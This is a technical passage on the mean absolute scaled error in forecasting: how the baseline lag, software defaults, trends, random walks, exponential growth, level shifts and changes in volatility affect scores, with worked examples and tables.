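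A forecaster who knew the wave exactly would have a mean absolute error of 0.80, all from noise. The MASE of this forecast is $0.80/3.42 = 0.23$ with the lag-1 naive baseline and $0.80/1.13 = 0.71$ with the lag-12 baseline.

| Forecast | MAE | MASE at lag 1 | MASE at lag 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The exact wave | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.13 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Naive, one step ahead | 3.42 | 1.00 | 3.03 |
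| Historical mean | 6.35 | 1.86 | 5.63 |

MASE at lag 1 compares a method's errors with the usual change from one month to the next. On this series, most of that change is the seasonal pattern, which can be predicted from last year's figures. MASE at lag 12 compares the errors with the usual change from the same month a year earlier. A method that misses by 2 on average scores 0.58 at lag 1, because it is more accurate than repeating last month's figure, and 1.77 at lag 12, because it is less accurate than repeating the figure from the same month last year.

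A seasonal lag can be the more lenient choice. The AR(1) series with $\phi = 0.9$ has no seasonality, and its value twelve months ago is a poor predictor of its current value. The best one-step forecast of that series has a MASE of 0.97 with a lag-1 baseline but only 0.36 with a lag-12 baseline.

No fixed factor converts a MASE from one lag to another. The ratio of the lag-1 score to the lag-12 score is $S_{12}/S_1$, which is 2.7 for the AR(1) series and 0.33 for the sine wave, and a reader needs the training data to calculate it. If papers don't state their lags, a worse forecast can therefore appear better. For the sine wave, a MASE of 0.33 could come from the seasonal naive forecast scaled at lag 1, and a MASE of 0.71 could come from the perfect forecast scaled at lag 12. Hewamalage and colleagues accordingly rule out comparing scaled errors across series or datasets that use different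 benchmarks.

*IND-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial series from nine sources, illustrates how much the two naive forecasts can differ on real data. It divides each method's MASE by that of the seasonal naive forecast, and the ordinary naive forecast scored 1.217. For five of the nine sources, the seasonal lag is 1 in every task, so the two forecasts are identical. The whole difference therefore comes from the other four sources, so the ordinary naive forecast's errors there were roughly one and a half times as large as the seasonal naive forecast's.

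### How precisely the training data determine the scale

The formulas above give the expected scale, but the actual scale is an average of $T-m$ differences and varies by chance from one stretch of data to another. For a single absolute normal difference, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is $\sqrt{\pi/2-1} = 0.76$. For the average of $n$ independent differences, it would be $0.76/\sqrt{n}$. A longer lag leaves fewer differences to average. For example, 24 monthly observations give 23 differences at lag 1 but only 12 at lag 12.

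Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) measured this variation in *Foundation or Formula?*, a simulation study intended mainly to compare classical methods with TimesFM-3, a 330-million-parameter forecasting model that Google released in August 2026. Because a very large training set may already include the public test data, they generated new series from nine known processes.

| Process | Behaviour | Lag used for MASE |
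| --- | --- | --- |
| AR(1), $\phi = 0.7$ | Returns to its mean after each shock | 1 |
| ARMA(1,1) | Like AR(1), but part of each shock carries over directly into the next value | 1 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | Wanders without returning, and rises on average | 1 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | Has a yearly pattern that slowly changes | 12 |
| Exponential smoothing process | Has a level, trend and yearly pattern that all slowly change | 12 |
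| Level with a break | Jumps by ten noise standard deviations, 70% of the way through the training data | 1 |
| Logistic growth | Grows and then levels off | 1 |
| Intermittent demand | Is zero in about 70% of periods | 1 |
| AR(1) with GARCH errors | Returns to its mean, with bursts of volatility | 1 |

For each of the nine processes, Ebrahim and El-Kotory generated 200 training series at each of four lengths: 24, 48, 96 and 200 observations. This made $9 \times 4 \times 200 = 7{,}200$ series, each followed by 12 holdout values. They compared TimesFM-3 with the seasonal naive forecast, automatic versions of ARIMA and exponential smoothing, the Theta method, and the average of the last three. The classical methods received the true seasonal period, while TimesFM-3 received only the training values. They fixed the processes, methods and measures in a written protocol before producing any forecasts.

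On the seasonal ARIMA process, the denominator of MASE had a coefficient of variation of 0.33 with 24 observations and 0.09 with 200. These values are higher than the 0.22 and 0.06 that independent differences would have given, because the seasonal differences of neighbouring months are correlated. If this January is well above last January, this February will probably be well above last February. The 12 seasonal differences from 24 observations therefore estimate the denominator only about as precisely as five independent ones would.

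A coefficient of variation of 0.33 is large enough to distort individual scores. If the scale is one standard deviation below its average, every MASE on that series rises by about half, and if it is one above, every MASE falls by a quarter. With 200 observations, a difference of one standard deviation changes MASE by about 10%.

More data did not help on the exponential smoothing process, where the coefficient was between 0.34 and 0.44 at every length, probably because this process has a changing trend. Some series develop a steep trend and others a flat one, so their scales differ however long the training period is. Ebrahim and El-Kotory call the absolute MASE levels in these seasonal scenarios imprecise. Their comparisons between methods are much less affected, because all methods on a series share the same denominator.

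Their results also show that forecasts can score above 1 against the lag-1 baseline even when little improvement is possible. On the AR(1) process, the formulas above imply that a forecaster who knew $\phi$ and $\mu$ exactly would still score about 1.23 over the 12 holdout periods. With 24 observations, an ARIMA model with the correct form but estimated parameters averaged 1.35, and TimesFM-3 averaged 1.42.

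On the seasonal ARIMA process, the seasonal naive forecast had an average MASE between 1.005 and 1.053. A value near 1 is expected because each of its errors up to 12 months ahead is a difference at lag 12. On the exponential smoothing process with 24 observations, automatic exponential smoothing averaged 3.03 and the seasonal naive forecast averaged 1.14. The software had not chosen a seasonal model for any of those series, and scaling at lag 12 makes such a failure obvious.

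### Software defaults

Several Python libraries calculate the scale from the training data and use lag 1 by default, including sktime and aeon (both in *mean_absolute_scaled_error*), tslearn (in *mase*) and Yohou. A user who passes seasonal data without setting the period gets the non-seasonal version of MASE. The R package mlr3forecast also uses the training series, but with the seasonal period as the lag.

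Two other R functions divide by the naive error on the holdout by default. The `mase` function in the Metrics package, documented in Quantargo's *Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, takes only the actual and predicted values as data, so it cannot use the training set. The version in yardstick, a tidymodels package, doesn't take training data either, but users can supply a training error through the optional argument `mae_train`. Both functions default to lag 1.

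| Software | Default lag | Data for the naive error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sktime, aeon, tslearn, Yohou | 1 | Training |
| mlr3forecast | Seasonal period | Training |
| Metrics | 1 | Holdout |
| yardstick | 1 | Holdout, unless the user supplies a training error |

An example from sktime's documentation shows how the baseline changes the score. The training values are 5, 0.5, 4, 6, 3, 5 and 2, the holdout values are 3, −0.5, 2, 7 and 2, and the forecasts are 2.5, 0, 2, 8 and 1.25. The MAE is 0.55. The six absolute training differences at lag 1 average 3, so sktime returns $0.55/3 = 0.18$. The four within the holdout average 4, so yardstick's default would give $0.55/4 = 0.14$. At lag 2 the training differences average 1.9, which gives a MASE of 0.29, about twice the yardstick value for the same forecasts.

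The examples in yardstick's documentation use solubility measurements of chemical compounds, which are not a time series. In the original row order, the MASE is 3.56. In ten random samples of 100 rows from the same data, it averages 0.24. The model and its typical errors are the same in both cases, but the naive error depends on the order of the rows. The rows are probably sorted by solubility, so neighbouring values are similar and the naive error is small until random sampling shuffles them. The documentation does tell users to sort their observations by time, and this example shows how much MASE can change if they don't.

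Libraries and papers also differ in how they handle a scale that is zero or can't be calculated. sktime returns a very large number if the training series is flat. *Hopformer* (2026), a paper on a forecasting model, leaves MASE undefined in such cases. Sample code for a custom MASE in AutoGluon's *Forecasting Time Series* replaces a missing scale with 1. A series too short to have any differences at the chosen lag would then contribute its unscaled MAE, in the series' own units.

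*GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, switches from the seasonal lag to lag 1 when the training series is no longer than the seasonal period. A monthly series with 12 observations therefore has a non-seasonal scale averaged over 11 differences, while one with 13 observations has a seasonal scale based on a single difference. That single difference can be close to zero by chance, and dividing by it inflates MASE, which is the same problem that relative errors have.

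### The lag for hourly, daily and weekly data

Nearly everyone uses lag 12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern, but analysts agree much less about other frequencies. R-bloggers' *Seasonal periods* (2014) explains that hourly data may have a daily cycle of 24 observations, a weekly cycle of 168 and a yearly cycle of 8,766. An analyst who can specify only one has to decide which is most important.

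Forecasters who evaluate thousands of series seldom look at each one. They usually take the lag from a table based on how often the data arrive, as *This Time is Different* (2025) notes in its definition of MASE. These tables differ. *Change seasonality of "D" to 7, and 52 for "W"* (2020), a request to the developers of the Python library GluonTS, lists the library's defaults as 24 for hourly data, 12 for monthly data, and 1 for both daily and weekly data. The request proposes 7 for daily and 52 for weekly data because a seasonality of 1, it argues, has no real benefit. It also quotes the daily settings from two forecasting models, 7 for Wavenet and 31 for DeepState.

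SAS, a commercial statistics package, uses a seasonal period of 7 for daily data and 52 for weekly data. *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting library, uses 24 for hourly, 7 for daily and 12 for monthly data. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) uses 4 for weekly data, and *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses 168 for hourly data.

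| Source | Hourly | Daily | Weekly | Monthly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GluonTS | 24 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| SAS | 24 | 7 | 52 | 12 |
| *Greykite* | 24 | 7 | – | 12 |
| *Hopformer* | 24 | 7 | – | – |
| *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* | – | 7 | 4 | 12 |
| *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* | 168 | – | – | – |

Lags 1 and 7 give very different scales for daily series that follow the working week. Suppose an office uses about 100 units of electricity on weekdays and 60 at weekends, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. At lag 7 the differences are all noise, and the scale is 2.26. At lag 1, two of the seven daily changes are about 40 and the other five are noise, so the scale is $(2\times40 + 5\times2.26)/7 = 13.0$. A forecast that misses by 4 on average scores 0.31 at lag 1, the GluonTS default,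 and 1.77 at lag 7, the SAS default. Hourly data have the same problem at lag 24, which compares Monday morning with Sunday morning, while lag 168 compares it with the previous Monday morning.

Lag 1 is still used for daily data with plausible weekly patterns. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* follows the GluonTS table, and *IND-Eval* uses lag 1 for its daily and weekly electricity and solar tasks. This may be reasonable for solar power, which does not depend on the day of the week. *FlowState* (2025) needed each dataset's seasonal period to configure a forecasting model, and found that the sampling frequency was not enough to determine it. It assumed a weekly cycle for transport, healthcare, sales and web data, but not for data from nature. One dataset did not appear to have even the daily cycle that its frequency suggested.

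The MASE formula published in a paper may not be the one the researchers used. *This Time is Different* follows GIFT-Eval, a widely used forecasting benchmark, and defines MASE using the seasonal naive error on the training data. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) also presents the GIFT-Eval metrics, but its formula uses the lag-1 naive error over the forecast period. This may only be a mistake in the write-up, since the paper follows the benchmark's official protocol elsewhere.

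*Forecasting solar power output in Ibadan* (Urhuerhi, Udomboso and Sigauke, 2025) gives the same kind of formula for hourly sunlight in Nigeria. If sunlight rises from 0 to 900 watts per square metre and falls back over 12 hours, it changes by an average of 150 an hour. A model that misses by 75 would then score 0.5 with a lag-1 baseline, even if repeating the previous day's value for the same hour would be more accurate.

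The same code can produce different MASE values over time. *fev-bench* (2025), another benchmark, warns that an update to pandas, the Python library many forecasters use to handle dates, can change how software infers a series' frequency, and with it the lag and the MASE. Its evaluation library therefore saves the full task specification with every score.

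## MASE on trends and random walks

### The argument for MASE on non-stationary series

The scale is a fair basis for judging later errors only if the typical difference between observations stays the same size. It does for linear trends and random walks, because their differences are stationary. If differences far apart in time are also nearly independent, their average size converges as observations accumulate. The scale is based on these differences, not on levels, so it converges to a value that describes the holdout as well as the training data.

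When a series has a trend, its mean changes as the record gets longer, so an error divided by the mean changes too. If a series rises by 1 each period from a start near zero, its first 100 values average about 50 and its first 200 about 100. An error of 5 is then about 10% of the mean for the shorter record and 5% for the longer one. The average absolute difference between consecutive values, which MASE divides by, is 1 for both.

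In his 2006 *Foresight* article, Hyndman argued that dividing by the mean assumes a stable mean, while MASE also suits data with a trend or a seasonal pattern. In their checklist of error measures, Hewamalage and colleagues also mark MASE as suitable for series with linear or exponential trends and for series with unit roots.

All this depends on the period-to-period differences being stationary, as Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi state in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error* (2017). Only then is the denominator a *consistent* estimator of the scale of the series, meaning that it gets arbitrarily close to the true value as the data grow. Linear trends and random walks meet this condition, but exponential growth, which the checklist puts in the same column as a linear trend, does not. Sudden jumps and changes in volatility violate it in other ways, which the next section covers.

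Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, approximated the expected MASE of the one-step-ahead naive forecast by dividing the expected size of the next change by the expected size of the past changes. If the differences are stationary, this ratio is 1, whether or not the series drifts upwards. In their simulations of a random walk with 15 past changes, the average MASE was 1.04. The average exceeds 1 because the scale varies by chance, and a scale that is too small raises the score more than one that is too large by the same amount lowers it.

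The first part of the argument holds up. But a scale can converge to a fixed number that does not measure how hard the series is to forecast, as the following calculations illustrate.

### A linear trend

Suppose a series rises by 1 per period and has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 around the line. A difference at lag $m$ then has mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. The mean absolute value of a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ is

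$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,e^{-\mu^2/2s^2}+\mu\left[1-2\Phi(-\mu/s)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. At lag 1 this gives $0.88 + 0.52 = 1.40$. At lag 12 practically every difference is positive, and the scale is 12.

A forecaster who knows the trend line makes errors only because of the noise, so the MAE is 0.80 at every horizon. The MASE is $0.80/1.40 = 0.57$ at lag 1 and $0.80/12 = 0.07$ at lag 12. Without the trend, the same forecaster would score 0.71 at both lags. The trend lowers the scores because the scale then includes the slope. A longer training period would not change any of these figures, because both scales have already converged.

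| Rise per period | MASE of the exact line at lag 1 | MASE of the exact line at lag 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The forecasts in all four rows have the same errors. The trend lowers MASE most at the seasonal lag, because each difference there includes a year's worth of trend. A rise of 0.1 a month is a tenth of the noise and has no visible effect on the score at lag 1, but it lowers the score at lag 12 by a quarter. Monthly series with a trend will therefore tend to produce low MASE values at lag 12, whatever the forecasting method.

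Poor forecasts benefit as well. The next table compares three forecasts of the series with slope 1, made one to twelve steps ahead.

| Forecast | MAE | MASE at lag 1 | MASE at lag 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The exact line | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Last value plus the known slope | 1.13 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Naive | 6.54 | 4.68 | 0.55 |

The naive forecast ignores the trend, and its average error is eight times that of the exact line. It still scores 0.55 at lag 12, because the baseline there repeats a value that is always twelve months old, while the naive forecast repeats one that is six and a half months old on average. With a trend this strong, the more recent value gives a much smaller error.

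Changing the benchmark can avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues define the denominator of MASE as the training error of some benchmark method, such as the naive forecast. If the benchmark adds the average past rise to the earlier value, the slope cancels from its errors. The scale is then 1.13 at both lags, and a forecast of the exact line scores 0.71 however steep the line is. However, the result is no longer comparable with an ordinary MASE. This benchmark also assumes that any forecaster could have predicted the trend, which is reasonable for a steady rise over many years but less so for one inferred from nine months of sales.

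### A random walk

On a random walk without drift, the naive forecast is the best possible one, and its typical error grows with the square root of the horizon. If the steps are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, its mean absolute error $h$ steps ahead is $0.80\,\sigma\sqrt{h}$. The scale at lag $m$ is the mean absolute sum of $m$ steps, $0.80\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$. In a long training series the expected score is therefore

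$$\frac{0.80\,\sigma\sqrt{h}}{0.80\,\sigma\sqrt{m}}=\sqrt{\frac{h}{m}}.$$

When MASE is scaled by the lag-1 naive error, the best possible forecast of a random walk scores 1 one step ahead, 2 four steps ahead and 3.46 twelve steps ahead, with an average of 2.44 over all twelve horizons. When it is scaled by the lag-12 naive error, the same forecasts average 0.70. Neither average is evidence for or against the forecasting method, because no method can do better.

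For one-step-ahead forecasts, MASE with a lag-1 scale works as its inventors intended. Chen and colleagues describe a published stock-price model with an average error of 1.3%, when the price moved by about 1.2% on an average day. The ratio of the two is about 1.1, which shows that the model did worse than a forecast of no change, even though its percentage error looks impressively low.

At longer horizons, the forecaster needs to know how large an unavoidable error is likely to be. In the Dow Jones example earlier, the naive forecast had a MASE of 3.32 over 42 days. A random walk would give an average MASE of 4.39 over that many steps, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 between stretches, so 3.32 is unremarkable. Errors from a single origin share most of their steps, so even 42 of them provide little information.

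A method that misreads a random walk does get a higher score. Suppose an analyst takes the wandering for a trend, fits a straight line to 100 observations and extends it. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, derived the approximate variance of the resulting errors:

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{6h}{5}+\frac{2T}{15}+\frac{6h^2}{5T}\right).$$

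For $T = 100$ and $h = 1$ this is $14.5\sigma^2$, mostly from the middle term. This term arises because the fitted line usually ends some distance from the last observation, and that distance grows with the length of the series. The standard deviation is $3.8\sigma$, and dividing by the lag-1 scale gives a MASE of 3.8.

| Forecast of a random walk | 1 step ahead | 4 steps ahead | 12 steps ahead |
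| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive, MASE at lag 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.46 |
| Fitted line, MASE at lag 1 | 3.81 | 4.28 | 5.43 |
| Naive, MASE at lag 12 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Fitted line, MASE at lag 12 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.57 |

The fitted line scores worse than the optimal forecast at every horizon and at both lags, necessarily, because the scale is the same for both methods. But a reader who doesn't know the horizon and lag behind each score could easily take the optimal forecast's 3.46 (twelve steps, lag 1) for a worse performance than the fitted line's 1.10 (one step, lag 12).

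The opposite mistake adds less error. Clements and Hendry show that if the series follows a known line plus noise, forecasting from the last value plus the slope doubles the error variance at every horizon. This raises the MAE by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, which accounts for the difference between 0.57 and 0.81 in the trend example.

A lag-1 MASE of 3 at twelve steps ahead would be slightly better than expected on a random walk but very poor on the trend series, where the best forecast scores 0.57 at every horizon. Trends and random walks are easy to confuse, so a forecaster will often not know which standard applies.

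### Exponential growth

Suppose a series starts at 100 and grows by exactly 5% a period for 100 periods, ending at 13,150. The first change was 5 and the last was 626, so the differences are far from stationary. The scale is the average change over the 100 periods, $(13{,}150-100)/100 = 130.5$. The next change will be 5% of 13,150, or 657.5, so the next naive forecast has a MASE of $657.5/130.5 = 5.04$.

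Growth has continued in the holdout exactly as before, though that score might suggest that something had gone wrong with the series. Good forecasts can also score poorly by this standard. A forecast within 1% of the next value, 13,808, can miss by as much as 138 and score 1.06.

Shrinking series have the reverse problem. If the series had fallen by 5% a period instead, it would end at 0.59. The scale would be 0.99, mostly because of the large early declines, and the next naive error would be only 0.03. The naive forecast would have a MASE of 0.03, so it would look excellent for a product that a company was phasing out.

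The calculation for 5% growth used only the first and last values of the series. This works for any series that never falls, because no change loses a minus sign when the forecaster takes absolute values. The intermediate observations cancel:

$$S_1=\frac{(Y_2-Y_1)+(Y_3-Y_2)+\dots+(Y_T-Y_{T-1})}{T-1}=\frac{Y_T-Y_1}{T-1}.$$

The lag-1 scale of a steadily rising series is its total change divided by $T-1$. If the rise is linear, it makes no difference where the record begins. If the rise accelerates, each additional year of old data adds a change smaller than the recent ones and lowers the average. With growth rate $g$ and $n = T-1$ past changes, the MASE of the next naive forecast is

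$$\frac{gn}{1-(1+g)^{-n}}.$$

For long records the denominator is close to 1, and the score is roughly the growth rate times the number of periods.

| Periods of 5% growth in the training data | Scale as a share of the last value | MASE of the next naive forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.86% | 1.30 |
| 20 | 3.12% | 1.60 |
| 50 | 1.83% | 2.74 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 5.04 |
| 200 | 0.50% | 10.00 |

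The forecast and its error are identical in every row. Using a seasonal lag does not help, because the same formula applies with $n = T-m$. On the 101 observations from 100 periods of growth, the lag-12 seasonal naive forecast of the next value has a MASE of 4.51.

This also affects tests with a rolling origin. If the training data expand from 50 periods of growth to 100 as the origin moves forward, the naive forecast's score rises from 2.74 to 5.04, and its accuracy appears to deteriorate. With a window fixed at the latest 50 periods, the score stays at 2.74. A shorter window brings the scale closer to current conditions but makes it noisier, because there are fewer differences to average. Taking logarithms turns constant growth into a linear trend, a remedy discussed later with percentage errors.

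Growth of this kind is common in economic data. Castle and colleagues studied the M4 competition, which compared forecasting methods on 100,000 series, and concluded that most of the series had roughly stationary growth rates, interrupted by occasional large shocks. Part of their evidence was that one-step naive forecasts of annual series from M3 and M4 had an average MASE well above 1, the value that stationary differences would imply. Simulated series with growth rates averaging 2.5%, a standard deviation of 10% and 15 past changes gave a MASE of 1.4, close to that of the real series. They suggest that the score could be used to test whether a series should be modelled in logarithms.

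They also simulated series resembling the annual M4 data, with average growth of about 3% a year, and forecast six years ahead. Each series had 28 training observations in one experiment and 250 in another, where the forecasting methods used only the last 40. The table shows results for the Theta method, which combines half of a linear trend with exponential smoothing, and for Cardt, their own combination of autoregressive and damped-trend forecasts. The percentage error is the symmetric kind, which divides each error by the average of the actual value and the forecast.

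| Method | Training observations | Symmetric percentage error | MASE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theta | 28 | 16.6 | 4.00 |
| Theta | 250 | 17.1 | 23.26 |
| Cardt | 28 | 13.9 | 3.22 |
| Cardt | 250 | 14.0 | 16.62 |

The forecasts had almost the same percentage errors in both experiments. MASE rose fivefold or more because the longer record included earlier years, when the series, and therefore their yearly changes, were much smaller. These results are averages over 10,000 series with different growth rates, and the fastest-growing series probably account for much of the increase.

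### One-step scales and multi-step forecasts

A series can change a great deal between the forecast origin and the date being forecast. Before MASE existed, Armstrong and Collopy, in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (1992), listed the amount of change over the forecast horizon among the technical issues in choosing an error measure, along with differences in scale and outliers. The usual MASE does not account for this change, because it divides errors at all horizons by the same number.

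In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler applied MASE to the M3 competition and plotted the lag-1 scores of four methods at each horizon, averaged over all series. These curves are hard to interpret. On random walks, the score of the best possible forecast would rise from 1 at one step to 4.24 at eighteen, so an upward slope need not mean that a method forecasts poorly at long horizons. The mix of series also changes with the horizon, because M3 required six forecasts of each yearly series, eight of each quarterly series and eighteen of each monthly series. The average covers only monthly data beyond eight steps, and this change in the mix can move the curve by itself.

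Castle and colleagues' simulated annual series show that a method's score can be a poor measure of its skill. The table includes Slawek Smyl's method, which combines exponential smoothing with a neural network and performed best on yearly, quarterly and monthly data in M4.

| | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive forecast, MASE | 1.63 | 2.71 | 4.94 | 7.51 |
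| Smyl's method, MASE | 1.37 | 2.06 | 3.27 | 4.67 |
| Smyl's method divided by naive | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The MASE of Smyl's method more than tripled from one step ahead to six, while its advantage over the naive forecast grew from 16% to 38%. The naive scores rise faster than $\sqrt{h}$ because these series have upward trends as well as random movement, and the naive forecast falls further behind the trend every year.

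The mismatch also distorts comparisons between kinds of data, because competitions use different lags and horizons for each kind. The next table compares Cardt's scores on the real M4 series with the naive forecast's expected score on a pure random walk, calculated as the average of $\sqrt{h/m}$ over the horizons.

| M4 series | Lag | Steps ahead | Naive forecast on a random walk | Cardt on the M4 data |
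| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly | 1 | 6 | 1.81 | 3.09 |
| Quarterly | 4 | 8 | 1.02 | 1.15 |
| Monthly | 12 | 18 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Weekly | 1 | 13 | 2.53 | 2.30 |
| Daily | 1 | 14 | 2.61 | 3.21 |
| Hourly | 24 | 48 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

Cardt's MASE is over three times as high on yearly data as on monthly data, although the monthly forecasts reach three times as many steps ahead. On random walks, the choice of lag and horizon alone would make the yearly score about twice as high, and growth can account for at least part of the rest. The M4 series are not random walks, and the hourly ones have strong daily patterns. Even so, the random-walk formula separates the three groups scored at lag 1, where Cardt's MASE is above 2, from the three scored at a seasonal lag, where it is close to 1.

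The remedy from Hewamalage and colleagues, matching the baseline's horizon to the forecast's, means dividing an error $h$ steps ahead by

$$S_h=\frac{1}{T-h}\sum_{t=h+1}^{T}\left|Y_t-Y_{t-h}\right|.$$

This scaling works on a long random walk because the numerator and denominator both grow with $\sqrt{h}$, so the naive forecast scores 1 at every horizon. A score above 1 therefore means the same thing at twelve steps as at one.

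Scaling by multi-step differences works less well when the training data are short. On a random walk with normal steps, 24 observations give 12 overlapping twelve-step differences, which estimate the scale about as precisely as two independent differences would. The coefficient of variation of this scale is 0.52, compared with 0.16 for the one-step scale, so the twelve-step score on any single series is almost useless. The shortest yearly series in M4 has 13 observations, which give seven overlapping six-step differences.

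Matching the scale to the forecast horizon distorts MASE on a linear trend. In the example with slope 1, the exact line has the same average error at every horizon, and it scores 0.57 throughout with the one-step scale. With matching horizons, its score falls from 0.57 at one step to 0.07 at twelve, because the baseline falls further behind the trend as the horizon lengthens. The forecasts therefore seem to improve with distance. The matched scale suits a random walk but not a trend, so the forecaster would have to know which kind of series it was before choosing a scale. Neither scale works for exponential growth, because the early differences are too small at any number of steps.

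Matching the horizons also removes information that a user may want. On a random walk, forecasts twelve steps ahead miss by 3.46 times as much as forecasts one step ahead, and someone planning stock or staff has to allow for that. The one-step scale preserves this difference because it divides all errors by the same number. With twelve different denominators, the average score over the horizons is no longer proportional to the overall MAE, so the two measures can rank two methods differently. Suppose the scale is 1 at one step and 3.5 at twelve. Method A misses by 1 and 3.5, and method B by 1.5 and 2.8. B has the lower MAE, 2.15 against 2.25, but A has the lower average score, 1.00 against 1.15. Dividing the overall MAE by the average of the scales avoids the reversal but gives up the separate standard for each horizon.

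For a single series, it is simplest to keep the one-step scale and report each horizon separately, with the naive forecast's score beside the method's. Adjusting the scale for the horizon is more useful for comparing datasets with different forecast horizons, mainly when the series are long and wander without much trend.

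## MASE after level shifts and changes in volatility

A level shift or a change in volatility, unlike a linear trend or a random walk, can leave MASE with a scale that does not suit the holdout. In a conference poster on demand forecasting, Davydenko (2010) listed structural breaks and outliers in a series' history among the weaknesses of MASE, citing Kolassa and Schütz (2007). A jump makes later forecasts look better than they are if it comes before the forecast origin, and worse if it comes after.

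### A jump inside the training data

Suppose a monthly series scatters around a fixed mean for 120 months, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. Its scale is 1.128 at any lag. Now suppose the mean jumps by 10 halfway through and stays there. At lag 1, only one of the 119 differences spans the jump, and its expected size is 10:

$$S_1 = \frac{118\times1.128+10}{119} = 1.20.$$

At lag 12, each of the first twelve months after the jump has its counterpart before it, so 12 of the 108 differences span the jump:

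$$S_{12} = \frac{96\times1.128+12\times10}{108} = 2.11.$$

The jump, now five years old, raises the scale by 7% at lag 1 and by 87% at the seasonal lag of 12. A forecaster who knows the new mean has the same MAE as before the jump, 0.80, but the MASE of these forecasts falls from 0.71 to 0.66 at lag 1 and to 0.38 at lag 12.

Poor forecasts also get better scores. A method with a mean absolute error of 2 scores 0.95 at lag 12, even though the seasonal naive forecast now has a mean absolute error of only 1.13.

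The effect shrinks as the record grows, because the same number of large differences enters a longer average.

| Months of training data | Rise in the scale at lag 1 | Rise in the scale at lag 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | 22% | 393% |
| 60 | 13% | 197% |
| 120 | 7% | 87% |
| 240 | 3% | 41% |

A single freak month behaves differently, because it enters the scale only twice at either lag. One that is 10 too high raises the scale of the 120-month series by 13% at lag 1 and 15% at lag 12. At a seasonal lag, then, a lasting shift does far more damage than an outlier of the same height. (Squared errors react more strongly to both, as a later section explains.)

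To measure how a break affects forecasting methods, researchers have to keep this change in the scale out of their results. Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) did so in *SynForecast* by measuring errors on the scale of the undisturbed series. They generated panels of 300 monthly series with 144 observations each, then made copies shifted by three standard deviations from a chosen month onward. They used three methods to forecast the last 18 months of both versions.

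Breaks did not affect the seasonal naive forecast unless they fell within the last observed season. Automatic exponential smoothing, which fits the whole history, lost a little accuracy when a break occurred six or more months before the forecast origin. NHITS, a neural network that received only the latest 18 observations, was much less accurate when a break fell inside that window, but older breaks hardly affected it.

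If the scale had been computed from the shifted series, the seasonal naive forecast would have appeared to improve after an old break, even though the break left its forecast errors unchanged. On pure noise with 126 training months, a shift of three standard deviations raises the lag-12 scale by 18%, which lowers every MASE by 15%.

### A jump at the origin or in the holdout

If the jump of 10 comes in the first month of the holdout, the training data don't include it, so the scale stays at 1.128. Forecasts of the old mean from a fixed origin miss by 10 and have a MASE of 8.86. The naive and seasonal naive forecasts do no better on average.

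The jump also obscures the differences between methods. Before it, forecasting the mean was 29% more accurate than the seasonal naive forecast, but afterwards the two have practically the same MAE. A forecast that had always been too high by 1 would score 7.98 and beat both, because its bias happened to be in the direction of the jump.

With a rolling origin, the methods can adjust to the shift as new observations arrive. Over twelve one-step forecasts, the naive forecast misses by 10 once and then recovers, for a lag-1 MASE of 1.66. The historical mean adjusts slowly and scores 8.5. The seasonal naive forecast repeats values from before the shift all year and scores 8.86. These scores separate the methods, but mostly by how fast they adapt to a new level.

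Hewamalage and colleagues show how MASE can mislead when a series changes at the forecast origin. In their example, the model's MASE was above 1, which usually means that it did worse than the seasonal naive benchmark, but the model's MAE on the holdout was lower than the benchmark's. Their checklist therefore rules out MASE for series with a level shift at the origin or within the forecast horizon, and allows it with caution when the shift is in the training data. The 120-month example suggests that very little caution is needed at lag 1 with a long record, but a great deal is needed at lag 12.

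### Changes in volatility

Suppose the mean stays the same but the standard deviation of the noise doubles after the forecast origin. The mean is still the best forecast, so no forecaster could have avoided the rise in MAE from 0.80 to 1.60. The scale is computed from the earlier, less noisy data, so the MASE also doubles, from 0.71 to 1.41.

If the noise halves instead, the best possible MASE falls to 0.35. A method with errors 50% larger than those of the best forecast then scores 0.53, which is lower than the best possible expected score before the change.

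Electricity prices often change in this way. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, points out that MASE is lower when the training period has price spikes and the holdout does not than when the two periods are swapped. For instance, if prices move by 20 euros from day to day in a year with spikes and by 5 in a calm year, the one-step naive forecast scores 0.25 when it is scaled on the year with spikes and tested on the calm one, and 4 when the years are swapped.

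Hewamalage and colleagues, by contrast, consider changing variance a minor problem for forecast evaluation because it doesn't alter the level of the series, and they approve MASE for such data in their checklist. This seems right for temporary bursts of volatility, provided the training data and the holdout each contain a representative share of them. It is wrong if the change lasts, or if the holdout is short enough to fall entirely inside one burst.

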